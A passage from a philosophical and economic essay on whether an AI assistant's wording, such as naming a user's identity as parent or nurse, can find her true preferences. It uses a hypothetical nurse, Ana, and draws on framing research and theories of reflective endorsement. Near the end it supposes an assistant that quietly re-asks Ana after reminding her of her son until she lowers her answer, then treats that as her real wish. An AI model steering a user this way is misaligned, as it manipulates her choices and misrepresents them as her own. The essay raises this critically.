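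Unlike a survey or an advertisement, an assistant can also respond to a complaint. Ana can ask why it mentioned her health, tell it that she cares just as much about her career, or ask it to repeat the question without the description. She first has to notice the description and think it worth mentioning. The investors who felt more influenced by the personal details also changed their rankings more often.

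## Is there a neutral question that finds the underlying preference?

Ana can ask the assistant to drop the description and just ask how many hours she would accept. On a hopeful view, she has an underlying preference, which the formal model calls her baseline, and a phrase such as "as someone who values health" pulls her answer away from it. Without the phrase, her answer should be what she really wants.

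This view is sometimes right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise it in general but accept something like it for energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product at different tariffs. Customers often don't choose the cheapest tariff, and we can fairly call this a mistake because anyone would rather pay less for the same electricity. Similarly, if a question led Ana to choose the worse paid of two otherwise identical jobs, a question that led her to the better paid one would be an improvement. But Ana's possible working hours can't be ranked by a single measure like price. More hours might help her career but leave her less time to sleep, and nothing outside her own judgement settles how much sleep a career gain is worth.

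### What a plain question leaves in place

Even if a question names no identity, Ana's situation may bring one to mind. Turner's theory predicts that the people around her affect which identity this is, so it may matter whether she reads the question on the ward or at breakfast with her son. A letter from a hospital about a nursing post may also make her think as a nurse before the assistant asks anything.

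Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The same question can therefore get different answers at different times, and neither time is obviously the neutral one. The experiment doesn't show that being on a ward makes Ana think as a nurse, because hunger isn't an identity.

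The form of the reply also affects which preference people express. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers chose between them, about half took each. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the second about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

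Slovic argues that these reversals happen because naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet. When he and two colleagues tested bets on prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the share of reversals was 24%, compared with 41% for bets on money.

The assistant faces the same difficulty because it has to ask for some form of reply. It could ask Ana to choose between a schedule with more evenings at home and one with more pay, or ask how much extra pay would make up for the lost evenings. Slovic reports that people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they fill in an amount. In one study, 67% chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive,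 and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. So Ana might choose the evenings at home but then ask for surprisingly little extra pay to give them up.

### The baseline is an assumption

An observer can't work out Ana's baseline from two answers, and a third doesn't help. In the earlier example with two identities, Ana had a baseline of 50 hours, a health norm of 40 and a professional norm of 60. She therefore answered 50 to the plain question, 47 after a mention of health and 53 after a mention of her profession.

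The same three answers could come from a baseline of 45, a health norm of 35 and a professional norm of 60, if her ordinary weights were 0.1 for health and 0.4 for her profession and the two wordings raised them to 0.4 and 0.6. In that case her profession would affect all three answers, and her answer to the plain question would be 5 hours above her baseline. Further wordings wouldn't settle the matter, because each would add one answer and at least one unknown weight.

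The baseline also probably isn't what Ana really wants, because it leaves out all her identity norms. Someone who didn't care at all what a good mother or nurse does might be very unlike Ana. Some of her norms may well be interference, such as a belief she picked up from a bullying manager that good nurses never refuse a shift. She might defend others as central to her life. The formula treats both kinds as pulling her away from her preference.

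### Preferences that people construct as they answer

Slovic quotes Tversky and Thaler, who compare three views of people's values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the first view, people have values and report them with some error, as they do their body temperature. On the second, they simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, they often construct their values while answering a question about them. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third view, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he gives jobs as one example. Ana may have a settled preference for tea over coffee but none about a 48-hour week in a post she has never held.

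If she constructs her answer, there is no underlying preference for a neutral question to find. The evidence for construction is strong but doesn't rule one out. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the betting experiments, hoping to discredit them. They added incentives and controlled for several other explanations, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those participants may have discovered what they wanted, but any consistent set of answers would have avoided the penalties, so they may only have learned to be consistent.

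A defender might also argue that choices reveal what people want and that prices are distorted. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that nearly two-thirds of the reversals occurred because people priced the riskier bet higher than their choices implied. But Slovic points out that "overpricing" here means only that the two methods disagree, so it doesn't show that the choices were right.

Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Ana constructs her answer from real considerations, and probably no wording would get her to accept 90 hours. Slovic and his colleagues compare the designers of surveys about environmental values to architects who help people build a defensible answer. Slovic also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if a doctor's explanation of the options helps construct the patient's preference, the doctor should recognise this and take care not to dominate.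 An assistant that believed its plain question was neutral would see no reason to take such care.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists defend the idea of an underlying preference by trying to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, rather than by looking for a neutral question. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent's preferences count as the person's own, but nobody explains how the agent arrives at them.

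Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, whose choice between cake and fruit in a cafeteria depends on which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this doesn't determine which is better, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the more prominent one, as Joe would. Correcting every error in Joe's reasoning may therefore not remove the effect of the display.

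A super-reasoning Ana would know what each extra hour would do to her sleep, her time with her son and her chances of promotion. She might still find that these facts don't determine how much lost sleep a promotion is worth. She could then lean towards 47 hours after a mention of health and 53 after a mention of her profession, without making a mistake in either case.

Infante and colleagues doubt the reply that a rational person must have a single ranking of her options. Even if that were true, they add, SuperReasoner would have to invent the missing preference, perhaps arbitrarily, and Joe would not have held it all along.

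Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification against the charge that it needs an inner agent. (An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economic theory.) He bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether people's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. This may make purification psychologically plausible, since a standard of consistency doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside anyone's head. But consistency alone wouldn't tell Ana which number to give, because she would be just as consistent always saying 47 as always saying 53.

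Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes, without claiming to have discovered the person's true home. Likewise, the assistant could put 50 hours in a draft as a workable figure that Ana can change, without claiming that she wanted it all along.

### Ranking options across wordings

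Other economists set aside the underlying preference and look for comparisons that hold whatever the wording. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a choice by the set of available options, $A$, and a frame, $f$, which is information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. They rank one option above another if the person would choose it over the other in every frame.

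Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently developed a similar approach. They call the features of a situation that affect choice without being relevant to the evaluation "ancillary conditions", $d$. If $C(X, d)$ is what the person is willing to choose from the options $X$ under condition $d$, then

$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every admissible } (X,d) \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both available}$$

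$x$ ranks above $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$. A situation is admissible if the analyst accepts her choices in it as a guide to what is good for her.

Suppose the only admissible wordings are one that mentions health, which gives Ana an ideal of 47 hours, and one that mentions her profession, which gives her an ideal of 53. In the formula, she always prefers the option nearer to her ideal, because the penalty is the same for equal distances above and below it.

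| Options (hours) | Choice after health wording | Choice after professional wording | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 or 52 | 48 | 52 | None |
| 50 or 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 above 70 |
| 45 or 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 above 45 |
| 45 or 52 | 45 | 52 | None |

The method ranks two options only if the point halfway between them is outside the range from 47 to 53. It ranks 47 above any lower number and 53 above any higher number. No number within the range ranks below any other. By this method, the assistant shouldn't accept 70 hours for Ana when 50 is available. But the method doesn't settle a choice between 48 and 52, or even show that moving her from 45 to 52 would be an improvement.

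Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking has no cycles, so a series of steps to better options can never bring Ana back to where she started. They also prove that it makes more distinctions than any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices. But admitting another wording can remove rankings and never add them. If Ana would say 44 after a question about being a parent, the undecided range widens to 44–53. An assistant can produce new wordings indefinitely, and Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if a theory covered every conceivable situation, choices might be almost useless as a guide.

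The method works better when the effect of wording is small. If each wording moved Ana by only an hour, the undecided range would run from 49 to 51, so it would hardly matter which question the assistant asked. The replications make small effects more believable than large ones, although they tested different cues.

The undecided range could mean that Ana has one incomplete ranking or that she uses a different complete ranking in each frame. Salant and Rubinstein show that, under certain conditions, a record of choices that omits the frames can't distinguish the two. One condition is that an option she chooses from each of two menus must also be her choice from the combined menu under some frame. Ana takes 50 over 52 after the health wording and 50 over 48 after the professional one, so the condition requires some wording, such as the plain question, after which she would take 50 with all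 three on offer.

If other wordings produce the rest of the numbers between 47 and 53, her choices would look the same whether she had one incomplete preference or several complete preferences that applied at different times. Salant and Rubinstein also doubt that choices and well-being are the same thing, so even a complete ranking might not show what is best for her.

### People whose answers don't change

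Goldin and Reck (2020) draw on people whose choices the frame doesn't change. Suppose a hospital asks a large group of nurses to choose between 48 and 52 hours, and a random half see the health wording and the others the professional wording. After the health wording 30% choose 52, and after the professional wording 60% do. (These figures are invented.)

If the professional wording never moves anyone *towards* 48, the 30% who choose 52 after the health wording would choose it after either, and the 40% who choose 48 after the professional wording would also choose it after either. The other 30% would switch. Among the 70% who are consistent, the share who choose 52 is

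$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.40} \approx 43\%$$

This calculation doesn't require asking the same nurse both versions of the question, but it depends on three assumptions. The two groups must be alike apart from the wording, which random assignment makes likely. The wording must push everyone it affects in the same direction. And a choice a person would make under either wording must reflect what they prefer.

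The assumption about direction is risky for identity frames because people disagree about norms. If 10% of the nurses think that a healthy person keeps busy and switch in the opposite direction, the observed shares could be the same, but only half the nurses would be consistent and 40% of those would prefer 52. The assumption about what consistent choices reveal is doubtful too. A nurse might choose 52 both times because she answers any question from a hospital as a nurse, but choose 48 if the question mentioned her children.

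To extend the result to the nurses who switch, we have to assume something about how their preferences compare with those of the consistent nurses. Without that assumption, the share of all nurses who prefer 52 could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, if the switchers have a preference at all. This might be enough for a hospital that is choosing a standard contract. It isn't much help to Ana, because she switches, and the choices of nurses who don't are only indirect evidence about her.

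### Which wordings should count

The analyst has to decide what is part of the option and what is a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If the assistant chose Ana's hours for her, she wouldn't have to answer a question, but she would still be tired after a long shift. The question's wording is therefore a frame, while the tiredness is part of the option. However, the reminder that long shifts gave her migraines is relevant to a rational assessment, so Salant and Rubinstein wouldn't count it as a frame. If Ana took "as a professional" to mean "considering only your career", her answers of 47 and 53 don't conflict either, because she was answering two different questions.

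If they do conflict, we could get a ranking by excluding one wording. Excluding the health wording ranks 52 above 48, and excluding the professional wording reverses the order. Ana's choices are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to decide which wording to exclude. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

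Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. If Ana thought the 52-hour schedule included paid breaks and it didn't, the assistant could reasonably disregard her choice of 52. It could check by asking her what she thought the schedule included. But she may understand the schedules accurately under both identity wordings. Someone could still object that the professional wording made her overlook her sleep, or that the health wording made her overlook her career.

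The assistant could instead ask Ana which question she would rather answer. Bernheim and Rangel treat such a choice between choices as just another choice made in a particular situation. Ana might prefer the health question at home and the professional question on the ward. Giving her second-order choice priority would need its own justification, and appealing to a third-order choice would raise the same problem.

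Simple rules have similar problems. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, consider whether a person's present self, her first self or the majority of her selves should have authority when her preferences change over time, and find each rule arbitrary. For Ana, the first two rules would make the result depend on which question the assistant asked last or first. A majority rule would make it depend on how many versions of each question the assistant counted. Bernheim and Rangel note that an unusual situation may be the best one for making a decision. If the hospital nearly always asks Ana about her hours during a shift, her answer in one conversation on holiday might still deserve more weight.

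The pattern of her choices therefore can't justify excluding a wording. A good reason could be evidence that she misunderstood the options, or a view about which of her answers is really hers, such as the one she would endorse after thinking it over.

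## Does reflection show which self should answer?

Many people would tell Ana to trust whichever answer she still approves of after thinking it over. Suppose she answers 45 hours to a question about her profession, goes for a walk, and decides she is glad to want such a demanding job. Her approval seems to give the answer an authority it lacked when she first gave it. Philosophers call this kind of approval reflective endorsement. If it works, it gives the assistant a reason, from Ana's own point of view, to prefer the answer that one wording produced. The economists' comparisons of her choices couldn't provide such a reason.

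### Wanting to be moved by a desire

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Ana wants a senior post, and she may or may not want to be someone with that ambition. Frankfurt would call the ambition a first-order desire and her wish about it a second-order desire.

Someone can have a second-order desire without wanting to act on the first-order one. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug, so that he can understand his addicted patients, but doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act.

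Frankfurt illustrates them with addicts who have the same irresistible craving. An unwilling addict hates his craving and always fights it in vain. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the wish to refrain, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take it. A willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't resist the craving either, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he has the will he wants. Someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on is a "wanton", like a very young child.

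Ana wants both the post and her evenings at home. If she wants her ambition to decide between them, then on Frankfurt's account she identifies with it, and 45 is more truly her answer than 32.

Forming a second-order volition requires less thought than the word "reflection" suggests. Frankfurt allows that a person may do it capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake, so Ana's preference for her ambition could be a passing mood. She might also have conflicting second-order desires, one to be ruled by ambition and another to be ruled by devotion to her son. If she can't resolve that conflict, Frankfurt says, she risks having no second-order volition, and in a severe case she becomes a "helpless bystander" to whatever moves her.

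### Why should the higher desire win?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Ana may want to be moved by her ambition without much caring whether that wish prevails over her wish to be a mother who is home at six. She would then be a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire could favor one of them, but it would need authority of its own, as would any desire of a higher order.

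Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He wrote that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thinks this answer just stops the series arbitrarily. If commitment matters, he adds, Ana could commit herself directly to a course of action, and the higher orders would be unnecessary.

Watson instead relies on what a person values, the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, describe as part of a good and defensible life. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they would like to win. Ana would ask whether running a ward is worth the missed evenings, and her answer would determine which desire she wanted to prevail.

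This helps distinguish identity norms that are interference from those that are central to a person's life, which the formula doesn't do. Watson describes someone who is reluctant to move away from her family only because of her upbringing. On reflection, she doesn't judge that she ought to stay, so she feels reluctance, and perhaps guilt, without valuing staying. Similarly, Ana may feel guilty about the 45-hour post because her own mother would have refused it. Watson would ask whether Ana herself thinks that a mother should refuse.

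Frankfurt answered Watson in *Identification and wholeheartedness*, first published in 1987. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, explains that Frankfurt admitted his earlier account was obscure but denied that stopping must be arbitrary. He gave the example of checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but she can reasonably stop when her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Likewise, if Ana has considered her ambition and has no remaining conflict or doubt, she can decide to stand by it. The decision makes the desire fully hers and constitutes what she really wants. Frankfurt calls someone who is fully resolved in this way wholehearted.

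The comparison has a weakness. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone adds it up, so agreement between checks is evidence of what that total is. If Ana has no settled preference before she decides, agreement between her checks shows only that she feels settled. Frankfurt could accept this, since he thinks her decision makes the preference hers. But on that view, deciding on 32 would also have made that preference hers.

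Peeters also describes an objection from the philosopher David Velleman, who draws on Freud's patient the Rat Man, a man who both loved and hated his father. Velleman argues that the Rat Man became ill because he acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. On this view, Frankfurt's advice to side with one feeling and treat its rival as an outsider resembles the disease more than the cure. Frankfurt replied that identification, unlike repression, doesn't hide a desire from consciousness. Ana might side with her ambition and still be aware that she misses her son. Even so, she might do better to accept both wishes as her own and compromise.

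In 1992 Frankfurt changed his account again and required only "satisfaction", the absence of any inclination to change one's state of mind. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) interpret his later notion of identification as acceptance, which doesn't require approval. Frankfurt likewise says in his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), that people may accept their desires "in weary resignation". Ana could identify with 45 hours in this sense simply because she had stopped arguing with herself.

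Scanlon, a moral philosopher, thinks these writings shift from the question of which desires belong to a person to an ideal of psychic health. The shift matters for the letter to the hospital because being at peace with a decision is probably good for Ana, but she could be at peace with more than one number.

### Korsgaard on identities and reasons

Christine Korsgaard gives identities a much larger role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She begins with the human ability to step back from an impulse. Ana can notice that she feels drawn to the post and ask whether that is a reason to accept it. Korsgaard argues that to call something a reason is to say that it has survived reflection, so Ana can't settle the question by looking harder at her desire.

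What survives reflection depends on how the person thinks of herself. Korsgaard uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Examples include being a parent, a nurse, a friend or a believer. Ana has a reason to attend her son's concert because she is his mother, and a reason to stay with a deteriorating patient because she is a nurse. Each role also forbids certain acts, and she would feel she had betrayed herself if she did them. The idea resembles Akerlof and Kranton's prescriptions, except that they aim to predict what people do and Korsgaard aims to explain why people ought to act in certain ways.

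Ana could have been someone else's mother or trained as an architect, and she could leave nursing next year. These identities are contingent, but Korsgaard argues that being human, in the sense of being an animal that reflects, is not. Because people can step back from their impulses, they need reasons in order to act, so they must have some conception of who they are. Philosophy News reproduces her conclusion that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all". Korsgaard then argues that people must value humanity in others too, and so arrives at morality. *"Practical Identity" and Morality According to Korsgaard* describes practical identity as both supporting this Kantian argument and connecting moral obligation to other aspects of who people are.

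### When the parent and the professional disagree

On Korsgaard's account, Ana's answers of 32 hours as a parent and 45 as a professional could both rest on genuine reasons. Her identity as a human being, which is inescapable, can sometimes settle such a conflict. Korsgaard writes that a good soldier obeys orders but a good human being doesn't massacre the innocent, and a lesser identity has to give way where it conflicts with humanity. A post that required Ana to treat patients while dangerously exhausted might fail this test.

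But a decent person can work 32 hours or 45. Being human requires Ana to have some practical identities and rules out monstrous ones, but it doesn't rank motherhood above nursing. Korsgaard doesn't claim that it does, and in the lectures on which the book is based, she leaves the question of how to negotiate among conflicting obligations for another day.

Reflection can still change the conflict by changing what the roles involve. Korsgaard discusses people who have lost faith in the ideals of masculinity and femininity. When they hear that aggressiveness isn't feminine, they ask people not to talk that way instead of arguing that it is, because they think such ideals stunt people. Ana might similarly decide that she no longer wants to measure herself against "a good mother is home in the evenings". The answer she gives as a parent could then rise without her caring any less about her son.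 An assistant that kept asking her what she would accept "as a parent" might not notice that the phrase now meant something different to her.

In the same book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objects to Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso endorses his code on reflection, so it seems to oblige him to carry out a killing as firmly as Ana's identity obliges her to care for patients. Korsgaard concedes that he has an obligation of a kind, but argues that if he kept reflecting, he would find his code incompatible with the value of humanity. Her reply depends on her argument about humanity, which is the most disputed part of her theory. A critic can grant that Ana can't act without valuing her humanity and still deny that this makes it valuable, because people might be unable to avoid a false belief.

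Fritz McDonald raises a different objection, that Korsgaard's approach doesn't adequately allow for responsibility for wrong or imprudent actions. If an action is Ana's own because it expresses an identity she endorses, it is unclear whose action it is when she signs up for 60 hours that none of her identities supports. Yet she signed the contract, and the hospital can reasonably hold her to it. McDonald suggested that Kantians borrow from Frankfurt to address this. The objection matters for an assistant because Ana's answer to its question can commit her even if the answer lacks the authority that reflection would give it.

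### Reflecting as the identity just brought to mind

Frankfurt and Korsgaard both rely on a person's ability to step back from her impulses. The research on salience raises the possibility that Ana steps back as a parent or as a professional, depending on which role the assistant has just mentioned. The argument has five steps, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

1. *A cue can bring an identity to mind.* This has the best support, since Benjamin, Choi and Fisher tested it directly when they checked their word puzzle.
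2. *The identity is still on her mind when she reflects.* This is likely if Ana reflects for a minute before replying, because experimenters normally measure choices soon after the cue. It is much less certain if she takes a week.
3. *It affects how she judges her desires, as well as which desires she has.* Oyserman's idea of procedural-readiness predicts this. LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk's participants were also less satisfied with a choice when they evaluated it with a different identity in mind. On the other side, the six Hong Kong experiments found no effect of cultural pictures on interpretation, and the women in Markus and Kunda's experiment changed how quickly they described themselves but not what they said.
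4. *She therefore tends to approve of the answer that the cue produced.* This is an inference. Nobody appears to have asked people to reflect on an answer to an assistant while varying the identity that the assistant named.
5. *Her approval therefore can't show that this answer has more authority than the one another cue would have produced.* No experiment could establish this step, which is a philosophical claim about what approval can prove.

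The formula shows how steps 4 and 5 fit together. Suppose Ana's ideal is 32 when she is thinking of her son and 45 when she is thinking of her profession. The formula penalizes a mismatch equally in either direction, so she prefers 32 when she reviews both numbers as a parent and 45, by the same margin, when she reviews them as a professional. Frankfurt's arithmetic example has a similar weakness, since someone who keeps misreading a 3 as an 8 will find that all her totals agree.

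Watson noticed something similar: a desire may "color" what seem to be a person's values, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts, and in a cool moment regrets its influence. Anger and drink work this way, but people can usually judge their effects from a sober time before or after. The effects of salience are harder to judge because Ana has some identity in mind at nearly every moment. When her thoughts of work fade, she may be at home beside her son, thinking as a parent. Watson also says that people can dissociate themselves from one set of ends only from the standpoint of another set that they accept, so he wouldn't expect her to find a standpoint outside all of them.

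The size of the effect also matters. The replications make a shift of an hour or two more believable than a shift of 13 hours. If a cue moved the number Ana approves of from 38 to 39 hours, the argument would still be sound, but she could ignore it.

Frankfurt has a reply that doesn't depend on measurement. He holds that a person becomes responsible for her attitudes by identifying with them, "whether or not it was" she who caused herself to have them. On this view, if Ana wholeheartedly accepts 45, it is hers even though an assistant's phrase started her thinking. This seems right about ownership. People owe many of their deepest commitments to accidents, such as which teacher they had. But the reply would apply equally to 32 if the assistant had mentioned her son. Both answers can be hers, so the reply gives no reason to send the hospital one rather than the other.

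It also would not excuse whoever wrote the question. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted. He concludes that the addict and the other person may both be *fully* responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. By the same reasoning, Ana could stand by her 45 hours, and a developer who chose the wording to get a high number could still be fully responsible for that number.

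### Reflecting again later, and elsewhere

The best reply to the argument is that Ana can consider the offer on the ward, at breakfast and on holiday, and look for an answer she approves of in all three settings. If she approves of the same number each time, a cue from one conversation can't be the reason.

She can also look for a range of hours rather than one ideal number. Suppose that at home she could stand behind any schedule of up to 40 hours, and on the ward any from 36 to 48. She would then approve of anything from 36 to 40 in both places, which excludes both of her first answers, 32 and 45. If her range on the ward began at 42, no schedule would be acceptable in both places, and she would have learned by reflecting that her roles really do conflict and one of them has to give way.

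Reflection over time can do more than average Ana's moods, because it can bring together facts she remembers in different settings. On the ward she might forget that her son's swimming lesson is on Thursdays, and at home she might forget how bored she was in her last junior post. A judgement that considers both has a better claim than either of her earlier ones because it takes more of her life into account.

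Someone still has to decide which settings count, and adding settings can only narrow the range Ana approves of everywhere, as with the economists' admissible wordings. If she thinks about the job only at work, her settings are too alike, and she learns little more from ten occasions than from one. If the letter has already been sent, her later approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Oyserman, people infer who they are partly from what they find themselves doing, so after a year Ana may sincerely endorse 45-hour weeks, though she might have endorsed 32-hour weeks just as sincerely if she had worked those instead.

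A quicker check is to notice the cue. Korsgaard describes a lawyer who could suppress a valid will so that a client's money would go to medical research instead of a worthless nephew. The lawyer disapproves of doing this, but she accepts Hume's theory that her disapproval comes from a general rule, and she believes that breaking the rule would do no harm here. Once she knows where the feeling comes from, she no longer regards it as a good reason, even if she can't get rid of it. Ana could similarly notice that she began worrying about her evenings only after the assistant mentioned her son, and discount the worry.

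But she may be wrong to. Korsgaard points out that the lawyer can question her new motive in the same way as her old one. Ana's confidence that she would be happy with 45 hours also has causes, and perhaps the assistant's phrase reminded her of something she had been avoiding. Learning what prompted a thought gives her a reason to look at it again, but she still has to decide whether it is a good one.

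Awareness also seemed to do little to protect the shoppers or the investors in the chatbot experiments. But neither experiment gave people time to reconsider or asked them to imagine the conversation without the cue. If Ana distrusts any number that follows a mention of her son, she may overcorrect and give one that neglects him.

Korsgaard writes that our knowledge of our own mental states is no more certain than our knowledge of anything else. Reflection can therefore be fallible evidence about what Ana should say, like a second opinion, without settling the matter.

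### Where people place the true self

Research on how people judge each other's "true selves" is a reason for an assistant to be cautious about helping Ana decide which answer is really hers. That holds even if she can't easily tell and the assistant has a record of what she has said in many moods.

In the first study of *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. They tended to think that someone who reformed had revealed who he was deep down, but that someone who went astray had departed from it. In the second study, the observers' own moral values affected the result, so people who disagreed about what was good also disagreed about which behaviour reflected the true self.

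The third study tested whether people identify the true self with feelings or with considered beliefs. One of its characters is Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and is himself attracted to men. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in the side of him that matched their own values, and the pattern didn't depend on whether that side was a belief or a feeling. This is a problem for the view that observers are detecting reflective endorsement. Mark endorses his belief and rejects his desire, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict rejects his, yet many observers would call the desire his true self.

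*The True Self*, a 2017 review by Nina Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, argues that people distinguish the true self from the self in general and think of it as moral and good. They do this when judging themselves as well as others, and the tendency appears in different cultures. Strohminger and her colleagues doubt that science could find a true self of this kind inside a person. In most of this research, people judge short descriptions of strangers, so the results show what they believe about true selves. They don't prove that nobody has one, or that close friends, who know far more, would make the same mistake to the same extent.

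The findings suggest that an assistant judging who Ana really is might favor the side of her that the people who shaped it admire. If its developers think that people who put their children first are better people, it might take 32 as the real Ana's answer and 45 as the product of pressure at work. If they admire dedication to the sick, it might decide that the nurse is the real Ana and the parent is merely tired. Either assistant could find plenty of support in Ana's full record. Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they may have acquired the same tendency, although this is an inference from research on people.

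Such a mistake would be hard to notice because it would feel like insight. An assistant that thought Ana's ambition a little selfish might never say so, and instead ask her again after reminding her of her son. When she lowered her number, the assistant would record that she had realized what she wanted all along.

Ana's own judgement has the same problem, since people see their own true selves as good too. Velleman makes a related objection to Frankfurt, that people who identify with some of their motives may be mistaking an ideal of themselves for themselves. If the assistant told Ana that deep down she was a devoted mother, she would probably agree, and the next day she might agree just as readily that she was a devoted nurse.

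## Choosing which identity to ask

Neither a plain wording nor reflection shows which of Ana's answers has the most authority, but the assistant still has to word its question somehow. There may be practical reasons to prefer one identity. For example, the decision might fall within one of her roles, or she might expect to live with the result mostly in one of them.

### Decisions that fall within a role

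Ana should think as a nurse when she works out a patient's next dose. She has the training to read the chart, the hospital holds her responsible for the result, and nothing she knows as a mother helps. If the patient is her son's age, thinking as a parent might make her hesitate to give an injection he needs. An assistant on the ward could reasonably address its question to "the nurse responsible for this patient".

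Ana's role as a nurse has authority on the dose because there is a right dose, whatever she would like it to be, and nurses know how to find it. The right working hours for her depend on what she wants, and nurses have no special knowledge of how to choose them. She learned in training what night shifts do to people, but not how many of her own evenings a senior post is worth to her.

The hospital could argue that it should ask her as a nurse because its letter is about a nursing post. But the hours also affect who collects her son from school and how much she sleeps, so the school could equally argue for asking her as a mother, and her doctor for asking her as a patient. Relevance can rule out identities that have no bearing on the job, such as being left-handed, but it can't rank the ones that do. Whoever classifies the decision as one about work, family or health has therefore more or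 less chosen which identity to ask.

Roles can conflict even in a decision about a dose. If the patient is Ana's own son, she is both his nurse and his mother. The sensible solution is for another nurse to take over, but she can't hand a decision about her own hours to a colleague in the same way.

### Living with the result

In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk found that people were less satisfied with a choice when they experienced the result with a different identity in mind from the one they had when choosing. This suggests asking Ana to choose with the identity she will have in mind when she experiences the result. Suppose she books a family holiday during a break at work. Thinking as a nurse who has just finished a run of nights, she might pick the quietest hotel on the list, then spend a week there as a mother whose son is bored. Asking her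 "as a parent" would probably lead to a choice she would be happier with.

The new post is harder, because she would live with it on the ward, at home and in bed at three in the morning. One answer is to count the time. In the formula, her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the hours she works and the hours she would choose in her current frame of mind. The number that minimises her average dissatisfaction is therefore the average of her answers, weighted by the share of time she spends in each frame of mind. Suppose she took the 45-hour post, was awake for 112 hours a week, and thought as a professional at work and as a parent the rest of the time. The best number would be

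$$\frac{45}{112}\times 45 + \frac{67}{112}\times 32 \approx 37$$

If she took a 32-hour post instead, the same calculation would give about 36, because she would spend more of her time as a parent. Neither wording of the question led to either number. The calculation treats every hour alike, so an hour on an ordinary Tuesday evening counts as much as an hour at her son's concert.

Regret is also an unreliable sign that a choice was wrong. Suppose Ana promises to stay on a short-staffed ward until the spring and regrets it every time she misses supper. Her regret shows that she gave something up, but she may still have been right to make the promise. The experiment also measured only the chooser's satisfaction, although Ana's hours would affect her son and her patients too.

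The two grounds can also conflict. If Ana sees a colleague make a serious drug error, deciding whether to report it is part of her role as a nurse, but she may live with the result mostly as a friend, if her coworkers stop sitting with her at lunch. Most people would say she should decide as a nurse, which suggests that avoiding regret matters less when a role brings duties to other people.

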